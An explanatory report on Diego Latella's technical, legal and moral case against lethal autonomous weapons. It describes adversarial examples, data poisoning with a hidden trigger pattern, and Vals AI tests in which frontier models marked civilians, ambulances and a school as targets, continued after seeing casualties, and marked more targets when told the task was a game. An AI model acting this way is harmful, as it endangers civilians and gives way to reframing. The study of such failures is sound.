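# Diego Latella's case against lethal autonomous weapons systems

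## Diego Latella, his public work and the terms of the debate

Diego Latella is an Italian computer scientist who opposes lethal autonomous weapons systems, the diplomatic name for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He argues that these weapons are too unpredictable to be trusted with life-and-death decisions, endanger international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), and make it harder to determine who is responsible for a war crime. He wants a binding treaty against them.

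Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Latella's part in the debate has mostly been Italian, and he signed nearly all of the case with other people. He usually speaks about computers, while the others speak about law and ethics.

### From software verification to disarmament

Latella made his career in Pisa at the Istituto di Scienza e Tecnologie dell'Informazione (ISTI), an institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's directory entry *Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo* lists him as a senior researcher whose main field is formal methods.

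Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking that software behaves as specified. The engineer writes the requirement in a logic with an exact meaning, describes the system as a set of possible states and the steps between them, and then proves, or lets a program check exhaustively, that no sequence of steps breaks the requirement. Suppose a missile must never detonate once its operator has sent an abort command. In temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, the rule becomes

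G (abort → G ¬detonate)

where G means "at every moment from now on". A model checker searches every reachable state of the model and either confirms the formula or returns a run that violates it. Ordinary testing covers only the runs somebody thought of trying.

But the guarantee is only as good as the requirement, and nobody has such a requirement for target recognition. No one can write down, in terms of pixels, what separates a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a shovel. Developers therefore turn to machine learning, in which they build a program by adjusting its parameters on example data instead of writing its rules by hand, so the examples take the place of the specification. This understandably bothers someone with Latella's training. In *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini (2023) call it wrong and dangerous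 to hand AI a problem that science does not yet understand, in the hope that enough data and computing power will solve it. They write that reliable systems need sound systems engineering.

Researchers do verify neural networks, as a sceptic could point out. They can prove, for instance, that no small change to a given image will alter the label a network assigns to it, but this doesn't prove that the label is correct.

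Latella's objection also has a history older than machine learning. He has been a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American organisation that in the 1980s criticised the software plans for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile shield. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an advisory panel on that project in 1985 because he thought nobody would ever have good grounds to trust its software. Parnas is one of three computer scientists whose views Latella and colleagues endorse by name. In this tradition, calling a system "untrustworthy" means that nobody can justify relying on it in advance, even if it works well on most days.

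Latella did the political side of his work through the Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo (USPID, the Union of Scientists for Disarmament), an association founded in 1982 that provides the public and institutions with analysis of arms control. In *An Introduction to USPID*, Latella (2014) presented this task as a moral imperative for its members and part of their social responsibility. The EU directory lists him as national secretary from 2010, but also lists his predecessor in the post until 2011. Francesco Forti, of the University of Pisa, had taken over the post by the time of USPID's *Convegno Virtuale Castiglioncello* (2021). Latella stayed active and sat on the organising committee of USPID's *Conflicts and nuclear risks* (2025), a conference held with the Pugwash movement of scientists.

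His tone is drier in informal settings. In *su The Guardian*, a mailing-list post sharing a November 2022 newspaper article about weaponised robots, Latella remarked that all this had been said over and over, but that repetition helps, perhaps, who knows. Below his name he quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1986 told colleagues to keep asking, "What is the final application and use of the products of my work?"

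### Interventions from 2018 to 2026

On 5 July 2018, Latella introduced and chaired a panel at a seminar in Rome, next door to the Italian parliament. According to the programme, USPID's *Killer robots* (2018), the subject was how fully autonomous weapons affect law, rights, the economy, ethics and warfare. The speakers were Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Raul Caruso of the Catholic University of Milan, and Guglielmo Tamburrini.

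Tamburrini is a philosopher in the department of electrical engineering and information technology at the University of Naples Federico II and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). His writings, including Tamburrini (2018), in *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome*, develop at length the moral case for a ban that Latella has put his name to in shorter form.

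The seminar's aim was to put autonomous weapons back on the parliamentary agenda. According to the organisers' unsigned concept note, 26 states then favoured a ban. Italy was not among them. Its government called a total ban or other general limits premature, and considered existing humanitarian law sufficient for judging weapons case by case. In December 2017 the deputy Stefano Quintarelli had proposed a motion to outlaw autonomous weapons, but parliament had preferred vaguer texts.

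Six months later, Latella gave a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence, Vulnerabilities, and Autonomous Weapons* (Latella, 2019), at the winter course of the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO), held in Andalo from 6 to 13 January. He served on ISODARCO's board. ISODARCO has put the lecture's title page and bibliography online. The bibliography lists ethical and legal work, including a 2017 article by Tamburrini and the jurist Daniele Amoroso, and a larger number of reports on cybersecurity. It also includes an article by Gerwin Klein and colleagues on the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter whose developers used formally verified software to protect it against cyber-attacks in flight. So Latella knew of a case in which his own discipline had been used successfully on an autonomous aircraft. The proofs in that case concern the separation between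 software components, which stops an intruder in one from reaching the others, and do not address whether a machine can tell whom to attack.

Latella's best-known example is that noise in an image could lead a robot to mistake a school bus for an ostrich. He gave it at the launch conference of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and it reached the press second-hand when Gonnelli asked the roboticist Marco Dorigo about it in *If a robot commits a war crime, who is responsible?*, an interview first published in the newspaper *il manifesto* on 10 April 2019. Gonnelli does not date the conference and may be using "launch" loosely, since Stop Killer Robots' *High-level outreach in Italy* places the Italian campaign's effective public launch on a 13 November when Enrico Letta was prime minister, which means 2013. Dorigo, who had signed two petitions against lethal autonomous weapons, was not surprised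 by the example, but he thought the decisive question was whether autonomous systems make more or fewer errors than the human-controlled systems they would replace.

The text with Latella's name on it that bears most directly on policy dates from the same months. Four people promoted the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate*, an appeal by researchers in AI, robotics, computing and related fields:

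- Daniele Amoroso, of the law department at the University of Cagliari and ICRAC
- Diego Latella, of CNR-ISTI and USPID
- Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the University of Naples Federico II and ICRAC
- Francesco Vignarca, of the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, the Italian disarmament network that coordinated the campaign in Italy

The promoters timed the Italian appeal for the CCW meeting of 25 to 29 March 2019. Italy was then drawing up national plans for AI, and the promoters begin by welcoming these before they turn to the moral responsibilities that come with the technology. They then make four moral and legal claims and ask Italy's government and parliament to support a treaty banning the weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) was a large international precedent. AI and robotics researchers announced it at a conference in July 2015, and it has more than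 34,000 signatures. Unlike that letter, the Italian appeal was addressed to national institutions and written with a specific diplomatic meeting in mind. No passage in the appeal is attributed to a single promoter, so none of its claims can be attributed to Latella alone.

The longest technical statement is the 2023 chapter Latella wrote with Tamburrini and Gian Piero Siroli of the University of Bologna. It appears in *Dai droni alle armi autonome* ("From drones to autonomous weapons"), an open-access volume edited by Francesca Farruggia, with a preface by the Nobel physicist Giorgio Parisi. The three explain machine learning to lay readers and argue that its present limits rule it out for critical military functions such as choosing whom to kill. They say this conclusion rests on technical considerations as well as on ethics and humanitarian law, and refer readers to other chapters for the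 last two. Latella and Tamburrini both spoke at the book's public presentation in Rome on 24 May 2023, according to the event poster (Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, *Dai droni alle armi autonome*, 2023).

Two years later, the same three people each wrote a chapter of *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025), a survey of military AI and the options for regulating it. The research institute Archivio Disarmo produced the September 2025 study with USPID, and the Italian foreign ministry helped pay for it without taking responsibility for its positions. Tamburrini wrote the first chapter, on human control, and Siroli the second, on the vulnerabilities of AI in war. Latella wrote the third, on the cybersecurity of military systems, chiefly American ones, and the danger that a cyber-attack could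 set off a nuclear crisis. The two chapters before his cover autonomous weapons.

The pattern held in 2026, when Latella and Tamburrini shared a slot on 25 June at a conference on nuclear proliferation at the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences. Their title was "AI and cyber vulnerabilities in command and control". According to the abstract in the academy's *Proliferazione/non-proliferazione nucleare, oggi (ricordando Francesco Calogero)* (2026), Latella's half covers the cyber vulnerabilities of military digital systems, including those that use AI, and their effect on nuclear stability. Tamburrini's half covers military AI itself: autonomous weapons, the cognitive limits of the people who supervise them, and the failure of diplomacy so far to regulate them. The Italian campaign met in the Senate on 15 January that year. Archivio Disarmo's press release,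 *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026), lists Vignarca among the speakers and does not mention Latella.

Latella's solo work on autonomous weapons therefore consists of the 2019 lecture and some passing remarks. His solo publications are mostly about cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, such as the 2025 chapter or a review of Herbert Lin's book on cyber threats to nuclear arsenals in the IRIAD Review's *Scienza e cultura della pace* (2022). This report assembles "Latella's case against autonomous weapons" from joint and public texts. The technical part is the most likely to be his own, given his training and the example he used in public, but its full written version has three authors.

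### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense, in its Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it almost identically, as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. In the Red Cross's description, a person activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a tank. That person does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the strike will occur.

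Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, so a weapon with simple hand-written rules can qualify. The Red Cross regards even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Under these definitions, autonomous weapons already exist. Amoroso, the jurist among the appeal's promoters, lists several in lecture slides for the Università di Macerata: the German MANTIS air-defence system, the South Korean sentry robot Super aEgis II, the British "fire-and-forget" missile Brimstone, and the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target.

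The 2019 appeal uses a narrower definition. In it, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo describes "completely" autonomous weapons as those that select and attack a target without meaningful human control, meaning supervision by someone informed and attentive enough to change or stop an attack. The Pentagon's definition expressly includes systems under an operator's supervision, so it covers an air-defence gun with an alert crew who can override it, which the promoters' definition may exclude. The promoters stated that autonomous weapons were still at an early stage of development and diffusion in 2019, which was defensible under their definition but already doubtful under the American one, given Amoroso's own examples.

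A remotely piloted drone falls outside both definitions because a person watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires, even if the drone flies itself for hours. Mines Action Canada's *L'appello dei militari per la messa al bando delle armi autonome*, a letter written for members of the armed forces, likewise distinguishes armed drones under a person's control from machines that can decide to kill without one. The distinction depends on the software rather than the airframe, so the same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if an update lets it choose its own target after the radio link fails.

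Decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans to people who formally take the decision, are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. *L'IA nell'azione bellica* (Tamburrini, 2024) treats them as a separate case, and Battistelli and colleagues base their 2025 study on the same distinction. Formally, a human approves each attack, but that officer may have only a few seconds and a name on a screen. Approval without enough time or information to judge the attack is only nominal control, yet a weapon that kills with such approval falls outside every definition given here.

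## The technical argument: unpredictable behaviour on the battlefield

The technical part of the case concerns weapons that recognise their targets with learned software. In the 2023 chapter, Latella and colleagues don't number their premises, but put in order the argument is roughly this:

1. A trained system is only as good as its data and its training.
2. Good data are hardest to get in war.
3. Different models give different answers to the same problem.
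4. Nobody, the programmers included, can say why a given input produces a given output.
5. Such systems sometimes fail grossly and unexpectedly, and an enemy can provoke the failure.
6. The selection and attack of targets cannot tolerate failures of this kind.

They rule out machine learning for choosing whom to kill but accept it in a supporting role, to give people a rough indication of what an object or situation might be.

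The argument doesn't apply to all autonomous weapons, because some run on hand-written rules. Most of the list is irrelevant to a naval gun that fires at anything fast, low and heading for the ship, but it matters for weapons that must tell one kind of person or vehicle from another by appearance.

### Training, testing and the shortage of good data

The chapter's example of training is the recognition of handwritten digits. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. People label each image with the digit it shows. The program turns the list into a set of probabilities, one for each possible digit, and the result depends on a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average error on the examples as small as possible:

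minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ cost(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the program's answer, and the cost is a number that grows with the error. Developers then test the program on a second set of labelled images not used in training. If the results are good enough, they put the program to use. Otherwise, they train it further or change the design.

Training adjusts the parameters to fit whatever patterns lower the error, including accidental ones, and there are far too many parameters for a person to work out from them why the system gave a particular answer. This is why Latella and colleagues call these systems black boxes.

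This is also why they worry about data. A program can become biased because its training examples don't represent the cases it will handle, because the examples are distorted, or because it had too little training. They cite a British medical school whose algorithm learned from the past decisions of a biased panel and rejected qualified women and minority applicants.

Their only remark about war is that battlefield data suffer, by definition, from the fog of war. The premise is more plausible than this remark suggests. An army preparing for a war would need labelled pictures of enemy fighters in clothing, terrain and weather that it can only guess at, and the fighters can change their clothing once the war begins. Engineers use the term distribution shift for the general problem that data after deployment differ from the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery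 using Machine Learning Models* (2026) illustrates it with a search-and-rescue drone. It adds that the computer on board is often weak, which limits both the recognition software and any extra program meant to notice that conditions have changed. This difficulty applies to any small aircraft. However, a long war produces a great deal of drone footage, so the shortage of data is less severe for an army that is already fighting one.

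The premise about different models proves little by itself, because developers can try several and keep the best, as the chapter recommends. An experiment by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, provides better evidence. They took four image classifiers trained to resist manipulation and searched for artificial pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight categories, including military planes, garbage trucks and lions, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. A participant's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time, but matched each classifier's answer only about half the time.

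The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because the two classifiers disagree on every picture by design. Exactly one matches any given person, so the average has to be 50%. A fairer measure comes from 17 other classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The experiment cannot show how often such pictures occur by chance, but it does show that software with respectable test scores can place the boundary between categories where people would not.

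### Adversarial examples and poisoned data

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a learned system misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014. Latella and colleagues illustrate it with the school bus and the ostrich. In symbols, the attacker starts from an image x and looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

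where ε is small, for instance 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation in 2015. Suppose the score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so imperceptible changes to each one add up to a large change in the score. Random noise has a much weaker effect because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

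According to Gonnelli, Latella said that image noise could make even a terrorist commando pass for an ostrich. Dust or a bad lens can make recognition worse, but the ostrich example comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately computed the change to the image. It is evidence of what an enemy could do, but offers little evidence of how often a system fails on its own.

An enemy normally can't reach the pixels inside a drone's camera, but it can change what is in front of the lens. The chapter cites Simen Thys and colleagues, who in 2019 used a printed patch to hide people from person-detection software. A weapon that mistakes a bus for an ostrich will presumably leave the bus alone, and enemies will mostly want to cause this kind of error to hide their own forces. The frightening error is mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. An enemy might want to cause that kind of error too,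 to discredit the weapon's owner or turn the weapon on its owner's troops.

In data poisoning, an attacker slips misleading examples into the training set so that the program learns the wrong thing. Latella and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that receives so many messages of one kind, all marked as legitimate, that it stops blocking them. Systems that keep learning from new data while in use are especially vulnerable. In the 2025 study by Battistelli and colleagues, Siroli adds that a poisoned system may work normally until a particular pattern appears. Ordinary testing would then miss the problem.

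The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated images, correctly labelled, to the training set. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 classifiers hardened in this way with ordinary ones. On a standard test of tiny images in ten categories, the most robust classifier gets 93.6% right normally and about 75% under attack, while the best ordinary one gets 99.5% right normally. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories, the 30 hardened classifiers average 73% normally and 47% under attack, although the attacker there may change each pixel only half as much. These results assume an attacker who can adjust every pixel, which few enemies in the field could do. But even without an attack, hardened classifiers make more errors than ordinary ones.

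### What an error rate leaves open

The error rate of a learned system is quite predictable. A developer who tests a classifier on enough images can say that it will err on about one in a hundred similar images, but can't say which ones.

An invented example, not taken from Latella or his co-authors, illustrates the difference. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and a classifier is right about 99% of the combatants and 99% of the civilians. It flags about 30 people as combatants, a third of whom are civilians. If winter coats or a new camera angle reduce its accuracy on civilians to 95%, and its accuracy on combatants stays the same, it flags about 69 people, of whom 49 are civilians.

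| Accuracy on civilians | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 19.8 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 19.8 | 49.0 | 71% |

With c civilians, k combatants, an error rate e on civilians and a detection rate h on combatants, the share in the last column is c·e / (c·e + k·h). Because c is much larger than k, a small change in e changes the share greatly.

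The same arithmetic applies to a human sentry who is right 99% of the time, so the example isn't by itself an argument against machines. But it makes a great deal depend on whether the 99% holds outside the laboratory. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) states the general rule that the conditions of the test are part of the claim. If a self-driving car does well on certain roads in certain weather, its makers have evidence for those conditions and need new evidence for any others.

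Armies have always used weapons that are predictable only on average. Gunners know how widely shells scatter, but not exactly where the next one will land. That scatter comes from physics that stays much the same from one war to the next, whereas a classifier's error rate can change between wars, or when the people under fire dress differently. This seems to be the best reason to treat a classifier's unpredictability as a separate problem.

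### Latella on the insecurity of military computers

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the weapon runs the software its makers tested. Latella gives reasons to doubt this in his chapter of the study by Battistelli and colleagues, which covers military systems with or without AI. His evidence is mostly American because the United States publishes the most, and he sees no reason to think other countries do better.

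Latella cites a 2013 study by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which said that the department's own teams of hackers could make every military exercise fail with quite unsophisticated methods. He also cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, which reported in 2018 that testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in almost all the weapon systems under development.

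Latella takes his incident figures from a 2022 GAO report. He counts more than 12,000 cyber-attacks on the Department of Defense between 2015 and 2021, although the percentages he gives imply a total of about 11,900. Attackers installed malicious software in 11,644 of the incidents and gained administrator privileges in 100. The yearly count fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 812 in 2020, then rose to 948 in 2021. The decline is weak evidence of progress because the records are so poor. Of the incident reports, 91% lack the date of discovery and 68% lack information on the method of attack. Of 30 incidents that the department considered critical, 29 never led to the report that should have informed commanders.

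The counts cover all the department's systems and don't show that anyone has taken control of a weapon. The 2018 finding is more relevant because it concerns weapons under development, but it is evidence against digital weapons of every kind, including those with a crew. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, which is partly why armies want autonomy. Autonomous weapons have a different disadvantage, because after an intrusion there may be nobody at the controls to notice that something is wrong.

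Latella's preferred remedy is to build security in from the start, using methods that keep flaws to a minimum. Engineers already know such methods, but outside a few sectors manufacturers find them too expensive and instead repair vulnerabilities after they are discovered. He worries that the makers of AI software seem to be falling into the same habit.

He stresses the nuclear danger most. Official US policy leaves open a nuclear response to extreme non-nuclear attacks, including those on civilian infrastructure or command and control. Both run on computers, so he concludes that a cyber-attack could provoke nuclear retaliation. Even a suspected cyber-attack could make leaders doubt their warning systems during a crisis.

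### Human error and machine error

Dorigo wanted to compare the error rates of machines and people, since people make mistakes too. In the interview with Gonnelli, Dorigo drew a parallel with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Latella and colleagues don't compare error rates. They write that errors of this sort cannot be tolerated in critical functions, an absolute standard that soldiers don't meet either. Some defenders of autonomous weapons go further and expect machines to obey the law better than soldiers do.

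Recent results give the objection some support. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people answered 71.3% of the questions about distance thresholds correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly. People did particularly badly when something had moved and they kept answering as if it hadn't. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. Judging distances is also a very different task from recognising a combatant.

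The absolute standard is hard to defend, and a better reply is that copies of a program share its weaknesses. Dorigo thought that more data would reduce machine errors without eliminating them, and that the remaining ones would probably stay very different from human errors. When a soldier mistakes a shepherd for a fighter, the soldier next to him may notice, but a thousand drones running the same software can all make that mistake on the same morning. An enemy who finds a weakness in one drone has also found it in the rest. Two forces could therefore have the same average error rate but make very different numbers of errors on their worst days. Dorigo's comparison is still the right one, but it has to include the worst days as well as the average. Neither he nor the chapter gives figures for either.

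### The argument four years later

The chapter is based on the technology of about 2022, and its authors twice limit their conclusion to the state of the art at that time. Parts of the text are now out of date. They wrote that no available system could transfer what it had learned in one field to another, and that superhuman AI was not to be expected in the near future. General-purpose models now work across many fields, and Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) open *Humanity's First Exam* with gold-medal performance at the world finals in programming and machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics.

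The same researchers test these models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their test has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a correct answer on every repeated try and every variant in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

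*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has a similar breakdown of 8,573 failures by 24 models. Perception accounts for 53% of them and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Another 41% are failures to infer what the picture doesn't show, such as a person's motives. In one failure in five, the model misidentifies an object, a person or a person's role, which is worrying because telling a fighter from a bystander is a similar task.

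Neither test involves weapons. Software built for one recognition task may do better at it than a general model, and Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. Still, although the chapter's remarks on general AI are now out of date, the weakness it described in 2023 persists in models far more capable than those available when it was written.

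Explainability, the research field that tries to show how black-box systems reach their outputs, has moved more slowly. Latella and colleagues thought it too early to judge. In 2025 Siroli wrote that it was advancing, but with a loss of performance that armed forces might not accept. They might not need explainability, though, if tests could provide good evidence that a weapon works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on such evidence before anyone knew how it worked.

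*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. Its concern is agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and keep a memory. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched such a system, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The review found that established tests rely on the assumptions that a system's behaviour has known bounds and stays stable over time. These assumptions are weaker for agentic systems, so good test results do not justify confidence in how such a system will behave in the field.

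Richard and colleagues leave conventional machine learning out of their review, so their finding doesn't apply directly to an image classifier in a loitering munition. They also think that the methods, if they mature, can support narrower claims, such as that a system stays within a defined mission or obeys limits enforced while it runs. Latella's discipline is well suited to such limits. An engineer can write "never fire outside this area" in coordinates and check the software against it, provided the navigation data are sound, but there is no such formula for "never fire at a civilian".

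## The legal and moral arguments shared with Guglielmo Tamburrini

The rule against attacking civilians comes from international humanitarian law. In the 2019 appeal, which Rete Italiana per il Disarmo published, Latella and the three other promoters make four claims about autonomous weapons:

- They seriously threaten respect for humanitarian law in war.
- They can break the chain of command and control, which makes it possible to identify those responsible for war crimes.
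- They let machines decide whether a human being lives or dies.
- They prevent potential victims from appealing to the humanity they share with their enemies.

The promoters add that autonomous weapons could speed up wars and amplify hostile interactions between machines until people can neither understand nor control them. Their appeal is short, and they don't argue for any of this at length. Tamburrini makes the arguments in his own work.

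In the 2023 book, Latella and colleagues leave ethics and law to chapters 5 and 9, which Tamburrini wrote alone. His chapter on ethics relies on the technical chapters for the limits of AI, and it too uses the example of the school bus and the ostrich. He groups the moral duties at stake under the laws of war, the chain of responsibility and human dignity. The appeal's claims fit these headings, and its claims about machines and victims both fall under dignity.

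### Compliance with the laws of war

Tamburrini relies on two rules in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Set out in steps, Tamburrini's argument is roughly this:

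1. Whoever attacks must apply both rules in the circumstances of the moment.
2. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision, so its software has to do part of this work.
3. No present or foreseeable software can do it as well as a competent, well-trained soldier.
4. No available test could show that a weapon had reached that level in real combat.
5. Commanders must therefore refuse to use such weapons, and states should suspend their development.

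His main example for the third step is surrender. The protocol protects fighters who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. People surrender with words, gestures and postures, some of them unconventional, and others understand them because they share much unspoken culture. Tamburrini doubts that anyone could write down all the signs for a machine. He also cites an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a slightly altered surface, and a classifier that had identified unaltered turtles almost every time classified it as a rifle. This is a better example than the ostrich because it shows software misclassifying a harmless thing as a threat.

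He is less convincing when he compares machines with soldiers. He cites a single 2019 report for the view that machines have so far clearly done worse, and he grants that image classifiers are often more accurate than people on average. The third step therefore depends on rare and difficult cases, which an average doesn't capture.

In his 2018 essay, Tamburrini discusses the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed for the border between the two Koreas. In one of its modes, it can open fire without human approval. Nobody may enter the demilitarised zone, so the gun mainly has to distinguish people from animals and from branches moving in the wind. It is poor at recognising gestures of surrender other than the stereotypical one, in which a soldier stands upright, facing the gun, with raised hands. Tamburrini also doubts that it could tell a defector running south from an attacker.

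He concludes that autonomy is a relation with at least four terms: a system *S* regularly performs a task *c*, without help from another system *S′*, in an environment *a*. A gun that works in an empty border zone may fail at the same task in a village. Before activating a weapon, a commander would have to judge whether it would work on that particular battlefield.

Tests are of limited help with that judgement. Engineers test factory robots in known surroundings, where they can predict and reproduce the main disturbances. An enemy tries to cause disturbances that nobody has thought of, through jamming, hacking or surprise. Testing is slow even without an enemy. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Waymo's driverless cars needed millions of miles of driving data and still work only in carefully mapped places. The article quotes Dario Amodei, the head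 of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence but considers today's leading AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz counts about 40 armed forces that have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Like the technical argument, the compliance argument has little force against autonomous weapons that only shoot down missiles. It supports a ban on weapons that hunt people among civilians better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

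Even perfect recognition of everything in view would not solve the problem of proportionality. The value of destroying a bridge depends on the plan of battle, and there is no agreed way to weigh a bridge against lives. Tamburrini writes that a commander also has to consider how an attack that kills civilians will affect the morale of the troops and the behaviour of the enemy. Morale may not count as a "concrete and direct" advantage, but the judgement is hard even without it. Tamburrini would let AI support such judgements as long as commanders make them. A commander could make the judgement before launching an autonomous weapon, as artillery officers do before they fire, but the longer the weapon then searches, the more likely it is that civilians have moved into the area since.

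### The Vals AI tests

The best recent evidence on distinction comes from *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), in which Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, gave 14 general-purpose models three tasks.

- **Drone images.** The researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine as a 3D scene, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it, imitating kamikaze, bomber and observer drones, and asked the models to mark targets.
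- **Battlefield survey.** The models reported whether people were visible below an observer drone. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw the casualties.
- **Satellite images.** The models marked and ranked targets in real pictures of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

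In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. According to InOltre's *Quando l'AI sceglie chi colpire* (2026), all 14 models marked a target in at least some trials, and seven did so in more than half. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6%. When the researchers described the task as a computer game, Claude's rate rose to 75% and GPT-6 Astra's to 92%.

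In the survey, most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run that Vals AI shows, GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although pictures of dead and wounded people followed 20 of its reports.

EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) gives the results for the school in Minab, with 32 trials for each condition:

| Model | Marked the school | Marked it when told the task was a game |
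|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

These percentages are easy to misread because marking a tank is not an error, and a model that refuses to answer can't mark a school. GPT-6 Astra's jump from 6% to 92% suggests that its low score came from refusals rather than good judgement. Vals AI studied whether models would help and did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war. It also considered general-purpose models too slow and demanding for live targeting on a drone.

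So the tests can't show whether machines do worse than soldiers. The real strike on Minab shows that armed forces with people in command also hit schools, although press reports that US forces used Claude for targeting in that war make it a poor example of unaided human judgement. But the tests show that some of the most capable models of late 2026 still mark ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, so Tamburrini's example isn't out of date. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) studies language models as possible decision aids in military crises. The models differed enough that the paper describes the choice between them as a choice about legal and moral risk.

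### Arkin's more lawful machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has done military research, thinks machines could one day obey the law better than soldiers. They might aim more precisely, and they don't panic. They also have no life to protect, so an army could program them to hold fire until the enemy's hostile intent is beyond doubt. Tamburrini accepts that these points carry moral weight. Arkin accepts that the technology isn't ready, and proposes a moratorium until experiments show with high probability that the weapons respect the law at least as well as competent, well-trained soldiers. The two agree about today's weapons but disagree about what should happen if the weapons ever meet that standard.

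There is little evidence from real wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American uses of AI for targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. But other things may have changed in the same period, and the software helped people find targets rather than attacking on its own. The finding weakens the case for optimism about military AI in general more than the case for Arkin's future machines.

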